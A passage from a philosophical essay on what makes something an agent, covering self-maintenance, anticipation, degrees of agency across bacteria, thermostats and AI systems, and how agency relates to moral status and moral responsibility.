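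In a living cell, the constraints maintain one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, and the enzymes help make the fats in the membrane. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence *closure of constraints*. The cell still takes in food and gives off waste, so the closure applies to the constraints but not to the matter and energy they channel. A thermostat has constraints too, but a factory made them, and if one breaks, someone has to replace it.

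The argument for norms starts from the fact that a cell's parts decay, so the cell will stop existing unless its activity replaces them. That activity in turn exists only because earlier activity maintained the parts. The cell's own organisation therefore sets a condition that its activity must meet to continue, and the activity succeeds or fails depending on whether it meets that condition. The same reasoning gives the parts their functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping helps to keep alive the body that keeps the heart alive.

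A critic can accept every step except the last and object that, although a cell needs sugar to continue, it doesn't follow that it *ought* to get any, or that running out is a failure and not just the end of a chemical process. The critic is right that nothing here yields an "ought" in the sense of a duty, but the argument doesn't need one. For the bacterium to have a norm of its own, the standard must not depend on anyone who applies it, and it doesn't. If every human being disappeared, bacteria would still starve or thrive, whereas there would no longer be a right temperature for any thermostat.

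A bacterium can also make mistakes by the standard of its own upkeep. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use. A cell that does this spends energy without helping to maintain itself. A candle under a thermostat can make it leave a room cold, but that is a mistake only by the standard of the people who want the room warm.

Barzegar and colleagues object that an account built on norms can hardly be minimal or fully naturalised. This would be a serious problem if the norms were something added to the chemistry, but self-maintenance is supposed to explain them in chemical terms. Self-maintenance could even help Barzegar and colleagues, who need to say why a chipped stone isn't using information about its earlier collisions. They could answer that nothing in the stone depends on how it rolls.

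### A thermostat inside the cell

Adler's finding also causes trouble, because if *E. coli* swims towards chemicals it can't use, its swimming depends on its receptors and not on how well it is feeding. The pathway from receptors to flagella then looks like a small thermostat inside a cell. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde insist that the agent must be involved *as a whole* and that no subsystem should drive it. Their example in the table is therefore a bacterium whose metabolism affects its swimming, so that it would stop pursuing a chemical that did it no good. This bacterium would also pass a simple version of the adaptation test. They leave open what to say about a reflex that helps the organism but works independently of the rest of it.

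In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), the philosopher Tyler Burge says he thinks agency begins well before perception or belief, in behaviour that has a function for the organism and that we can attribute to the whole organism, not just to one of its parts. His examples include a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by coordinating the beating of tiny hairs on its surface. Digestion also has a function, but it goes on inside an animal and isn't something the animal does. This gives a reasonable answer to Frankfurt's puzzle about the pupil of the eye, because the pupil's widening is the response of one part, whereas a spider walks by coordinating its whole body.

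On Burge's view, the swimming of *E. coli* could count as agency even if a single pathway controls it, because the whole cell swims. A critic might object that the whole car also moves when the cruise control adjusts its speed. Burge can reply that a car has only the functions people give it. But then the distinction depends mainly on the organism having functions of its own, and we still need an account, like Moreno and Mossio's, of where those functions come from.

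Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), want to show that an organism as a whole can cause things, so that not all the causing is done by its molecules. Four of their eight criteria describe how the system keeps itself together: it maintains itself away from equilibrium with its surroundings (thermodynamic autonomy), it persists as its materials change, it is active without needing an external trigger, and its parts work as an integrated whole. Two concern levels of description. The microscopic details must leave some room for the higher level to affect what happens, and many different microscopic arrangements must be able to realise the same higher-level state. The last two are historicity (the system's past has shaped how it responds) and norms at the level of the agent.

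The bacterium does well on most of these criteria. The thermostat does badly on those about upkeep, though many different arrangements of metal can realise its "contact closed" state. As on Steward's account, it would fail even without the requirement of indeterminacy.

### In light of possible futures

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think self-maintenance isn't enough for agency. In *A Matter of Time*, they distinguish four conditions that other writers often conflate.

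| Condition | What the system does | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the constraints it needs while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a vortex |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states in which it can keep going | Something that just settles into equilibrium, or whose goal comes from outside |
| Agency | Changes its coupling with the environment in light of possible futures | A regulator with fixed sensors and a fixed target |
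| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, what it can do and what matters to it | A system that only adjusts settings within a fixed range |

López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a model of a complete cell and remove one relation at a time. The full model contains machinery that makes the cell's parts, machinery that assembles them, and a route from an external signal to an internal signal to a response. Without that route, the model still describes a cell that builds itself, but the cell can no longer change how it interacts with its environment. They call this cell autonomous but not an agent. They warn that their conditions for agency are not stages of evolution. For example, a virus outside a host isn't autonomous, although viruses evolve and have large effects through the cells they infect.

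This version of agency restricts the influence definition. An agent still changes which later courses of events are likely, but it must do so in advance, by adjusting its own coupling with the environment, using sensing and control machinery that it maintains itself. This excludes the stone, which changes the meadow's future without adjusting anything. It also excludes a cell that only repairs damage after it happens, and the thermostat, which adjusts the room's future with machinery that somebody else made and has to repair.

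López-Díaz and Gershenson count a system as anticipating the future if traces of its past, maintained by its organisation, bias what comes next. They say that anticipation needs no separate predictor, so their phrase "in light of possible futures" does not imply that the system imagines what might happen. The bacterium's chemical record of recent concentrations seems to fit. When sugar has been increasing for the last few seconds, there is usually more ahead, so a longer run tends to help. This comes close to a mindless form of reading (d), on which an agent selects a trajectory because of what it contains.

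To make anticipation testable, they propose measuring two quantities. The first is how much knowing the system's internal state, in addition to its present surroundings, improves predictions of whether it will stay viable. The second is how much worse its actions serve its viability after an intervention that disrupts that internal state without doing general damage. Both must be above zero. If the internal state predicts viability but disrupting it has no effect, it may be only a by-product. If disrupting it has an effect but it predicts nothing, the system may be using ordinary feedback.

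A modern heating controller would do well on both counts if we took a warm house as its version of viability. Suppose it has learned that the house takes 50 minutes to warm up, so it starts heating at ten past five to be ready for six. The stored figure helps us predict the temperature at six, and if someone scrambled it, the rooms would be cold. Anticipation alone therefore doesn't separate bacteria from machines, so the distinction has to rest on self-maintenance. López-Díaz and Gershenson have another measure for this. They list the parts that turn signals into responses, weight each by its importance for survival, and calculate the share that the system both needs and makes for itself. The controller scores 0. A cell that made three of its four equally important receptors, while an experimenter supplied the fourth, would score 0.75.

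This measure gives an odd result for a woman with a cochlear implant. She hears through a device that her body neither made nor can repair, so her score is lower than it would be with ordinary hearing, but she is no less an agent. Counting her clinic visits as part of how she maintains the implant doesn't fully solve this, because the clinic's staff and suppliers do much of the maintaining, as the designers did all the adapting for the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't offer the measure as a score for agency. They call their whole set of measures preliminary and say that none is sufficient without the others.

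### Fires and hurricanes

A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane is fuelled by warm, moist air from the sea. As the moisture condenses, it releases heat, which makes the air rise. This lowers the pressure at the surface and draws in more moist air. Both keep themselves going for a time and stop if they run out of what they need. If self-maintenance is enough to give a system norms, a hurricane seems to fail when it reaches land.

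López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that the flame doesn't produce or repair what sustains it. That is true of the wick and the wax, but less clearly true of the air currents, which the flame produces and which help sustain it. The hurricane has no wick, and its own winds channel the air that feeds it. Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Moreno gave a better reply in 2009 when they required the system to produce several distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. A cell's membrane, enzymes and pumps do different jobs and depend on one another, whereas a flame is much the same throughout. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, since a hurricane also has distinct parts, including an eye, a wall of cloud around it and bands of rain.

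López-Díaz and Gershenson group Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde with writers who equate agency with stability and are therefore too permissive. That is unfair, because Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three separate conditions, but their formal definition does have a gap that seems to let in some fires. A flame seems to qualify as an individual because burning, vaporising and drawing in air depend on one another and would each run down alone. An agent must also change its coupling with the environment in a way that helps to maintain the agent. A forest fire does this when its heat dries the trees in its path.

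The fire can't do anything different when things go badly. It dries the trees ahead whether or not it is running out of fuel. The philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes systems that only maintain themselves from those that are *recursively* self-maintaining, which can switch from one kind of interaction to another as conditions change. *E. coli* swims straight while the sugar concentration is rising and tumbles when it isn't. As López-Díaz and Gershenson explain, Bickhard thinks each interaction presupposes something about the world, for instance that swimming this way leads to food, and the presupposition can be false. A fire that burns towards a river hasn't made this kind of mistake, because it had no other way of burning that would have suited the conditions there.

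This reply works, but it combines two requirements. One is selective response, the ability to switch, which thermostats have and fires lack. The other is self-maintenance, which fires have at least weakly but thermostats don't. A bacterium has both, and its switching helps it maintain itself.

### Acting against survival

People go on hunger strike, smoke, and run into burning houses. If an agent's norms come from keeping itself alive, these look like malfunctions, or not like actions at all, even though a hunger striker acts as deliberately as anyone can.

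Barandiaran and his co-authors anticipated the objection. Their definition requires only that an action help maintain *some* of the processes that make up the agent, and these need not be metabolic. They think habits, patterns of brain activity and ways of life can also sustain themselves, and so can go well or badly by their own standards. On this view, a smoker's habit survives by producing the craving that leads to the next cigarette, and a hunger striker maintains her commitment to a cause at the expense of her body. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) similarly traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

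The reply makes sense of lasting commitments and habits, but it is less convincing for a single act. A man who has never done anything brave might run into a burning house to save a stranger's child and die there. We could say that he was maintaining his idea of himself, but if we find a self-maintaining process behind every action, the condition no longer excludes much. It might not even exclude a tremor, which sustains its own rhythm for a while.

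Failed actions raise a similar problem. The prisoner who throws herself at a bolted door doesn't maintain anything by doing so, and neither does a bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical. Taken literally, the definition implies that these aren't actions, although the normativity condition was supposed to explain how an action can fail. The sensible reading is that a *way* of acting must generally contribute to the agent's upkeep, even if some instances don't. The definition allows this reading because it describes an agent relative to a particular coupling with its environment, not to a single movement.

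The neutrophil in Rogers's film is another awkward case. Neutrophils are short-lived and often die after engulfing bacteria, so the chase protects the person rather than the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues allow a system with its own norms to contain others, and they treat the immune system as one level. The neutrophil may therefore be pursuing the body's norm and not its own. Animals that die in the course of reproducing, such as Pacific salmon that swim upstream to spawn, raise the same difficulty. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno have proposed treating parents and offspring as one organisation that maintains itself across generations. That explains why spawning has a function, but it makes the norm belong to this larger organisation and not to the individual fish.

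### Groups and machines

None of the three conditions refers to carbon or cells. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for minimal agency, at least when staying alive requires regulating the environment to some degree, but they deny that it is necessary. So groups and machines can count as agents in principle, though the account may exclude them in practice.

Companies do fairly well, since they replace staff who leave, have departments that depend on one another, and change their prices to avoid going bankrupt. Before calling such a group an agent, López-Díaz and Gershenson ask for evidence that it regenerates its own constraints, that it has a norm of its own viability, and that its sensing and control aren't just those of its members. The last is hard to show for a small firm in which the owner decides everything. And some groups act without trying to last. A committee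 that raises money for a bridge, for example, succeeds by its own standard even though it dissolves when the bridge opens.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger keeps itself running, which is more than a thermostat does, but its motor and casing don't depend on the charge. The robot can sit for a year with a flat battery and work again once recharged, whereas an *E. coli* cell that has starved to death won't revive when someone adds sugar. López-Díaz and Gershenson apply the same reasoning to a trained language model considered alone. It doesn't make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or the standards people use to judge its output, so it isn't autonomous in their sense. They allow that it could be part of a larger system that maintained itself, in which case the larger system would be the agent.

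A critic may find it perverse to rank a program below a bacterium that can only run and tumble, even if the program can plan, negotiate and change its policy whenever the consequences change. Defenders can answer that they are explaining where goals come from, not how cleverly something pursues them. That answer is fair if they claim only to describe one basic kind of agency, and López-Díaz and Gershenson do present theirs as a theory of *biological* agency. But it doesn't show that a system without self-maintenance can't be an agent of some other kind.

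### Do free-energy accounts draw the line?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a single principle that would cover cells, brains and many other things. Something that lasts must stay within a limited range of states, as a fish stays in water. The surprise of a state *s* is −log₂ *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of finding the system in that state. If a fish is in water 99 per cent of the time, being in water has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and being out of it about 6.6 bits. *Free energy*, in Friston's sense, is never smaller than surprise, and a system could reduce it using only its own states. According to the *free-energy principle*, things that persist behave as if they were keeping free energy low, either by revising their expectations or by acting to make them come true.

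The theory uses a *Markov blanket* to separate a system from its surroundings. In a diagram of causes, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the diagram. In the thermostat, the metal strip's blanket consists of the room temperature, the contact, and the dial, which also affects whether the contact closes. Since even a strip of metal has a Markov blanket, finding one doesn't show that we have found an agent.

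Low surprise is equally common. The stone is almost always on the stream bed, so finding it there is unsurprising. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that pendulums, power grids and candles may also fit descriptions of this kind. The principle therefore doesn't clearly separate agents from non-agents. They also object that it gets the explanation backwards, because a cell membrane exists only as long as the cell keeps repairing it, and a statistical boundary in a model can't explain the repairs.

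Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and three co-authors defended the principle in 2018 by distinguishing "mere" active inference, which they found even in two pendulum clocks that fall into step, from the adaptive kind found in organisms. An adaptive system has a model that includes the future, so it can choose actions by their expected results. Julian Kiverstein and colleagues defended the principle differently, by giving each component process its own blanket and asking whether the processes keep one another going. Both proposals can exclude the pendulum clocks, but they do so by adding anticipation or mutual maintenance to the principle. López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that researchers should first establish by experiment that a system maintains itself, and only then use the mathematics of free energy to describe how.

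## Does agency come in degrees, and does moral status follow them?

We can avoid arguing about whether a thermostat is an agent by saying that agency comes in degrees. An informal ranking might give a rock no agency. Water has very slightly more, because it leaks through any crack in a dam, though it can't climb over the top. A thermostat has a little more than water, since it keeps a room warm in changing weather, and a person has far more than any of them. William James described the two ends of this scale in 1890. When a card separates iron filings from a magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, but when a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he looks for another way to reach her.

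This ranking is plausible, but it doesn't measure influence. Water that bursts a dam can destroy a valley, while a thermostat warms one house, yet the thermostat ranks higher because it can overcome more of the obstacles to a particular result.

The conditions that philosophers and scientists have proposed for agency can be arranged on one scale, but some systems don't fit it. Everything has causal efficacy, thermostats also respond selectively, mice also adapt to consequences, and people have autonomous agency because they originate their actions and regulate them by their own norms. A bacterium has norms of its own, though it may adapt less than a reinforcement learning procedure that has none. There may therefore be several scales, or one scale that applies only to systems that meet some minimum requirement.

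### Reacting, remembering and changing the rules

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues propose a three-class scale that sorts systems by how they turn inputs into outputs rather than by what they achieve.

A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. If *I*(*t*) is the input at time *t* and *R*(*t*) is the output, then

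*R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*).

Here α is a multiplier that may change over time but never depends on the input, and ε is random noise. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows α can work out the input from the output. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule *T*, which may filter the input, apply a threshold to it or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done:

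*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + εₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

The function *G* updates the rule after each output. Kagan and colleagues hold that every agent must belong to Class III, but they do not claim that everything in Class III is an agent.

Three simulated devices illustrate the classes. The first, a "thermostatic switch", followed its input instantly. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Given a regular wave as input, it produced different currents at the same voltage depending on what had come before, but each cycle repeated the last. The third was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity in response to its recent activity. Its cycles drifted, and the timing of its output slowly shifted relative to the input. An experimenter could look for this kind of drift without knowing what a device is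 made of or what it is for.

By Kagan and colleagues' own definitions, the on/off thermostats they put in Class I belong in Class II with the "bang-bang" ones. A closed contact shows that the room is cold, but not whether it is at 18 degrees or 5, so we can't work out the input from the output. The simulated switch is in Class I only because it follows a clock signal that doesn't depend on the input, which makes it more like a timer than a thermostat.

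These mistakes don't affect the main claim, since neither class is supposed to contain agents. Kagan and colleagues have a bigger problem when they say that even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold belongs in Class I. If it adjusts the threshold because of how its earlier heating turned out, its rule changes with its own past output, and it fits the equations for Class III.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe a system. The third device changes its sensitivity according to fixed equations, so we could treat its sensitivity as one more internal state and say that the whole device follows a single fixed rule, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency is relative to a frame of reference, but their test requires choosing which quantities are states and which are parts of the rule. They could answer that the sensitivity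 changes much more slowly than the current, which is a reasonable basis for the choice, but that difference in speed is a matter of degree.

Class III also seems to include rivers. Heavy rain makes a river run faster, the faster water deepens the channel, and the deeper channel changes how the river responds to the next storm. This shows that a system can be in a higher class without having more agency, since few people would rank a river above an ordinary thermostat. It isn't a counterexample to a condition that is only supposed to be necessary. But Kagan and colleagues suggest in passing that adaptivity could count as a minimal expression of agency, and the river is a good reason not to accept that.

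### Influence as one dimension among several

The philosopher Leonard Dung gives up on a single scale. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes an agent by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: it seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations.
- *Autonomy*: it can start acting without someone setting it going, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
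- *Efficacy*: its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without anyone else's help.
- *Planning*: it can take steps now that will pay off only later.
- *Intentionality*: it can act for reasons and reflect on them.

Each dimension has its own degrees. At the low end of goal-directedness, we can usefully predict a system's behavior by attributing a goal to it. At the high end, the system chooses actions by working out what they will lead to and how much it values the result. Psychologists can test for the difference. Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught rats to press a lever for food and then separately taught them to associate the food with illness. The rats then pressed the lever less, even in a test where the lever delivered no food. A rat acting purely from habit would have kept pressing.

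In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Two of them, *autonomy* and *efficacy*, have the same names as two of Dung's. The others are *goal complexity* and *generality*, the range of tasks a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to be able to match safeguards to each system.

Their efficacy grade adds points for how much a system can change its environment to points for the kind of environment it is. A system gets 1 point for constrained impact, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive. It gets no more points if it acts only in a simulation, 1 more if it affects the world through people, and 2 more if it acts on physical things directly. A system that can only observe gets 0 overall. AlphaGo gets 1, because it affects nothing except a game of Go.

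If we applied the same grades to the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, it would get 3 + 2 = 5, the highest grade available. It would not earn marks for autonomy just because nobody was controlling it, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy by the tasks a system can perform without direction, and the asteroid had no tasks. It also had no goal, so they would not count it as an agent, whatever its other grades.

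Dung reaches the same verdict for a different reason. He counts an effect towards efficacy only if it comes from goal-directed behaviour, and he gives anything without a goal a zero on all five dimensions. His example is a robot that picks its movements at random. It can move around and knock things over without help, but it isn't an agent because its movements have no purpose. The table compares the asteroid with three other cases. The rows for the asteroid and the thermostat apply Dung's definitions to cases he doesn't discuss.

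| Case | Effect on the world | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Enormous | None | None | None | None | None |
| Thermostat | Small | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline | None | None |
| Bacterium | Tiny | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | None | None |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | Small | High | High | Little or none | High | High |

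A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but can't move, though she can usually communicate with her eyes. Dung says her agency is diminished because she has to rely on other people to change anything around her. But she is clearly an agent, and she scores as high as anyone on the other four dimensions. The influence definition uses only the second column, where the asteroid scores by far the highest.

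Dung's efficacy measures independence, since it counts only effects that no one else mediates. This makes it a poor measure of influence, even among agents. A general who gives orders from a desk can change far more than any of her soldiers, but she does it entirely through other people, so those changes don't count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel handle this case better, since their grades allow for large effects that pass through people. They suggest using empowerment to measure impact on a scale from 0 to 1, but empowerment is measured in bits and has no fixed upper limit, so someone would first have to choose a maximum to divide by.

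Efficacy also differs from the other dimensions because it can change while the system stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one AI model may have very different profiles depending on which tools people connect to it. Similarly, a prisoner gains efficacy when a guard unlocks her cell, although she has not changed.

### More, less or neither

With several dimensions, we can't always say which of two systems has more agency. Dung offers a rule for when we can. One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for four AI systems, most of them now old, show how far this rule gets us:

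| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The rule settles three of the six pairs. Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. But the car is more autonomous and has more efficacy than Claude, while Claude can do a wider range of tasks, so neither has more agency than the other. Adding up the grades would put the car ahead by 14 to 13, but only by assuming, without any reason, that a step in autonomy is worth exactly as much as a step in generality.

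In this sense, agency comes in degrees without forming a single scale. People who rank the same systems often disagree because they look at different properties. For example, someone worried about accidents will look at efficacy, while someone hiring an assistant will look at generality.

### Is there a minimum?

Both sets of dimensions include having a goal as a minimum requirement. Other recent accounts also set a minimum. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe agency as a spectrum, but place a system on it only if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The thermostat is first in their table of examples, but they exclude it because it can't adapt. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also offer their model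 as a threshold for artificial agents.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a higher minimum. An agent must perceive its situation, have commitments, weigh what matters at the moment, respect constraints on what it may do, and revise all of these in response to feedback. A system that lacks any of the five isn't an agent, however capable it is otherwise. Among systems that have all five, those that have them more fully have more agency.

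The best argument for a minimum is that some scales apply only to certain things. People can be better or worse at chess, but a stone has no level of skill because it doesn't play. Similarly, we can ask how far ahead someone plans or how independently she pursues her goals, but these questions make no sense for something without goals. Without a minimum, the stone in the stream has a little agency and the asteroid has a great deal.

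The main argument against a minimum for agency is that any threshold looks arbitrary. In Dennett's series of ever more capable thermostats, no single improvement seems to turn a device into an agent. Evolution and child development are gradual too. Ferreira requires each of the five elements to be present "at least in part", so we would still have to decide how small a part is enough.

This objection shows that the line is vague, but it doesn't show that the two sides are the same. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, yet a baby is not even slightly an adult. A theory can likewise have clear cases on both sides of a threshold and treat the thermostat as a borderline case. The objection works better against people who make a great deal depend on the threshold. If a small improvement to a thermostat gave it rights, we would need a very good reason for drawing the line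 there.

### From influence to moral status

Something has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake, so that we can owe it something directly. A vandal who smashes a marble statue may wrong its owner and everyone who liked to look at it, but he doesn't wrong the marble. If agency gives a thing moral status, the influence definition has a strange consequence:

1. Anything that changes which later courses of events are possible or likely is an agent.
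2. Every agent has moral status.
3. A stone in a stream changes which later courses of events are possible or likely.
4. So the stone has moral status.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is true. Few people would accept the conclusion, and it is hard to say what accepting it would involve, since nothing we could do to the stone would be good or bad for it. We therefore have to reject the first or second premise. Anyone who follows Latour in calling the stone an actor, or Alvarez and Hyman in calling acid an agent, should reject the second.

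If moral status follows agency, treating agency as a matter of degree still leads to implausible results. Suppose a stone has a tiny amount of agency and so a millionth of a person's moral status. A lorry carrying 20 tonnes of gravel, with stones of 10 grams each, contains two million of them. If we could add up their moral status, the load would matter as much as two people. And if moral status increased with influence, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would have mattered more than any one of them.

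The philosopher Marc Wilcox accepts the second premise but rejects the first. In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (2020), he defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which he considers necessary and sufficient for moral status. This excludes stones, forests and coral reefs. He adds that we may still have duties not to destroy a reef, even though it lacks moral status, either for the sake of agents or because its beauty is valuable in itself.

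### Which agents matter?

According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences such as joy and pain. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough for moral status, but they disagree about whether it is necessary. If sentience is necessary, agency alone never gives a thing moral status, and the second premise is false even on a narrow definition of agency. Kagan and colleagues hold a related view, that only conscious agency would give a system moral status.

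Jeff Sebo's work on animals gives agency a larger role. In *Can Animals Share Agency?* (2013), he distinguishes *perceptual agency*, which humans share with many other animals, from *propositional agency*, which only humans have. Roughly, a perceptual agent acts on how things appear to it, as a dog does when it sees a ball and runs after it, or a woman does when she catches a ball without thinking. A propositional agent can also act on a judgement about what it has reason to do. In *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), Sebo argues that humans and other animals have the same kind of moral status insofar as they exercise the same kind of agency.

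This makes moral status depend on what kind of agency a being has rather than how much. Wilcox explains that Sebo thinks animals that are agents have rights to life, liberty and property, given certain assumptions about interests and rights, but doesn't claim that a being must be an agent to have moral status. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, also resists a sliding scale and argues that humans and sentient animals have equal moral status, meaning that we should give equal weight to similar interests. On this view, a pig's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a person's, even though the pig can't plan a career.

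Wilcox hopes to end the contest between agency and sentience by showing that the same beings have both. His argument from sentience to agency has four steps:

1. A sentient being has pleasant and unpleasant feelings.
2. On the most widely accepted accounts of pleasure, such feelings come from satisfying or frustrating a desire for something for its own sake. A farmer who tastes a cherry only to check whether the crop is ready gets no pleasure from satisfying that desire.
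3. Desires represent what they are desires for, so a being with desires can represent things. It can therefore probably also have beliefs, or simpler states that do the same job.
4. A desire and a suitable belief together give the being a motivating reason, and a being that can act on such reasons is an agent.

The final step faces a possible counterexample. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the weather but can't do anything. If such creatures are possible, they have feelings and desires without agency, and it would still be wrong to make them suffer. Wilcox replies that real sentient beings always seem to have some desires that motivate them, such as desires for food or water. That is a fair point about animals, but Wilcox claims that sentient beings are *necessarily* agents, and one possible exception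 is enough to refute that.

The Weather Watchers have a good claim to moral status even though they have no influence on the future, so influence is not necessary for moral status. It is not sufficient either, because the stone has influence but no such claim.

The other half of Wilcox's thesis, that every agent is sentient, is also open to doubt. A company may set goals, weigh reasons and act on them, but it doesn't feel anything. Dung describes agency without mentioning consciousness, so his account permits a system that gets the highest possible score on all five dimensions and has no experiences. He says we don't know whether the laws of nature allow such a system.

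In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider whether such a system would have moral status. They suggest that "robust agency", a capacity for sophisticated planning and pursuit of goals, might be enough for moral consideration, even without experience. The blog post *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* questions this, arguing that welfare normally requires that things can go better or worse *for* someone, and that it is unclear how they could if nobody experiences the frustration of a goal.

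A defender of robust agency can point to harms that people never experience. If a woman's husband deceives her for 40 years and she never finds out, her life seems to have gone worse than she believed. But she is sentient, so the example doesn't show that a being with no feelings can be harmed.

The account of norms as self-maintenance implies that things go better or worse for a bacterium, whether or not it feels anything. If that were enough for moral status, killing bacteria by washing one's hands would be a serious moral matter. Defenders of robust agency therefore need to base moral status on something that a planning machine could have and a bacterium lacks.

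Dung suggests which feature of agency might ground moral status, without endorsing the view. Having goals gives a system interests of a sort, but those interests may not matter *to* it. Planning extends its interests further into the future, which might help explain why killing it would be wrong, but an interest isn't morally important just because it is long-term. The most promising candidate is the highest level of intentionality, at which a system can reflect on its goals and endorse or reject them. Endorsing a goal is a way of caring about it, and Dung says this may be why the system's interests would matter morally. The view excludes bacteria, but it may also exclude babies and many animals, so it is more plausible as an additional route to moral status than as a replacement for sentience.

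Dung gives efficacy no role in any of this. He brings it up when he asks whether advanced AI could be dangerous, because a system that needs people to carry out its plans is easier to stop.

### Being answerable

Being a moral agent is different from having moral status, and neither implies the other. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* describes a moral agent as one that is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. We owe a newborn baby a great deal, but nobody blames her for crying at night. We hold a company to account for polluting a river, but if its owners close it down, they may wrong the staff and not the company.

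Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a broad view of moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without an outside trigger (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it responds (adaptability). They add that whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. For them, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, feelings or intentions.

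The last condition is about influence, because it concerns only what the agent's actions can bring about. But the stone fails the first three, so it isn't a moral agent even if it floods a meadow and drowns a flock of sheep. Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. A program that wrongly refuses people loans may be accountable as the source of the harm, even if it isn't to blame. They think we can respond by monitoring, changing, disconnecting or deleting it.

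A critic can reply that we do the same with a faulty boiler. An engineer who replaces the boiler finds and removes the source of the trouble, but she doesn't hold the boiler to account. Floridi and Sanders are right that finding the source of a harm is useful even when nobody is to blame. But calling someone "accountable" usually also implies that it makes sense to ask her why she did something and to expect an answer.

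Some replies to Floridi concern agency itself. He has more recently described language models as agents without intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* argues in response that AI research needs a narrower sense of "agent", in which things can be "up to" the agent. Taylor objected to calling acid an agent for much the same reason. In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) describes a wider tension of this kind, since AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

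Jen Semler takes a position between Floridi and his critics. According to MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she thinks a moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. She argues that none of these capacities requires consciousness. This standard is much more demanding than causing good or evil, and the loan program would fail it because it has no concept of unfairness. But if Semler is right, a system could one day be answerable for what it does without being sentient. On the view that only sentient beings have moral status, we could then blame the system for breaking a promise to us, even though we couldn't wrong it.

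Confusing the two questions can make a machine's effects look like an argument for its rights. *Short Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a reply to Long, Sebo and colleagues, considered whether AI systems might have moral status indirectly, because of the morally good or bad things they produce. In a November 2025 edit, it concluded that this route probably doesn't lead to moral status, since moral status means concern for a thing in itself. Producing good or bad things might show that the systems are moral agents, which would be a reason to work on making them safe but wouldn't help the case for giving them rights.

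Ferreira thinks we can assign responsibility without blaming the system. On his account, if an AI agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, they are answerable for what it does within the authority they gave it. If it acts for nobody, its current owner is responsible. He also thinks every agent should have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down. Dog owners are already in this position, since they have to answer for it when their dog bites a postman.
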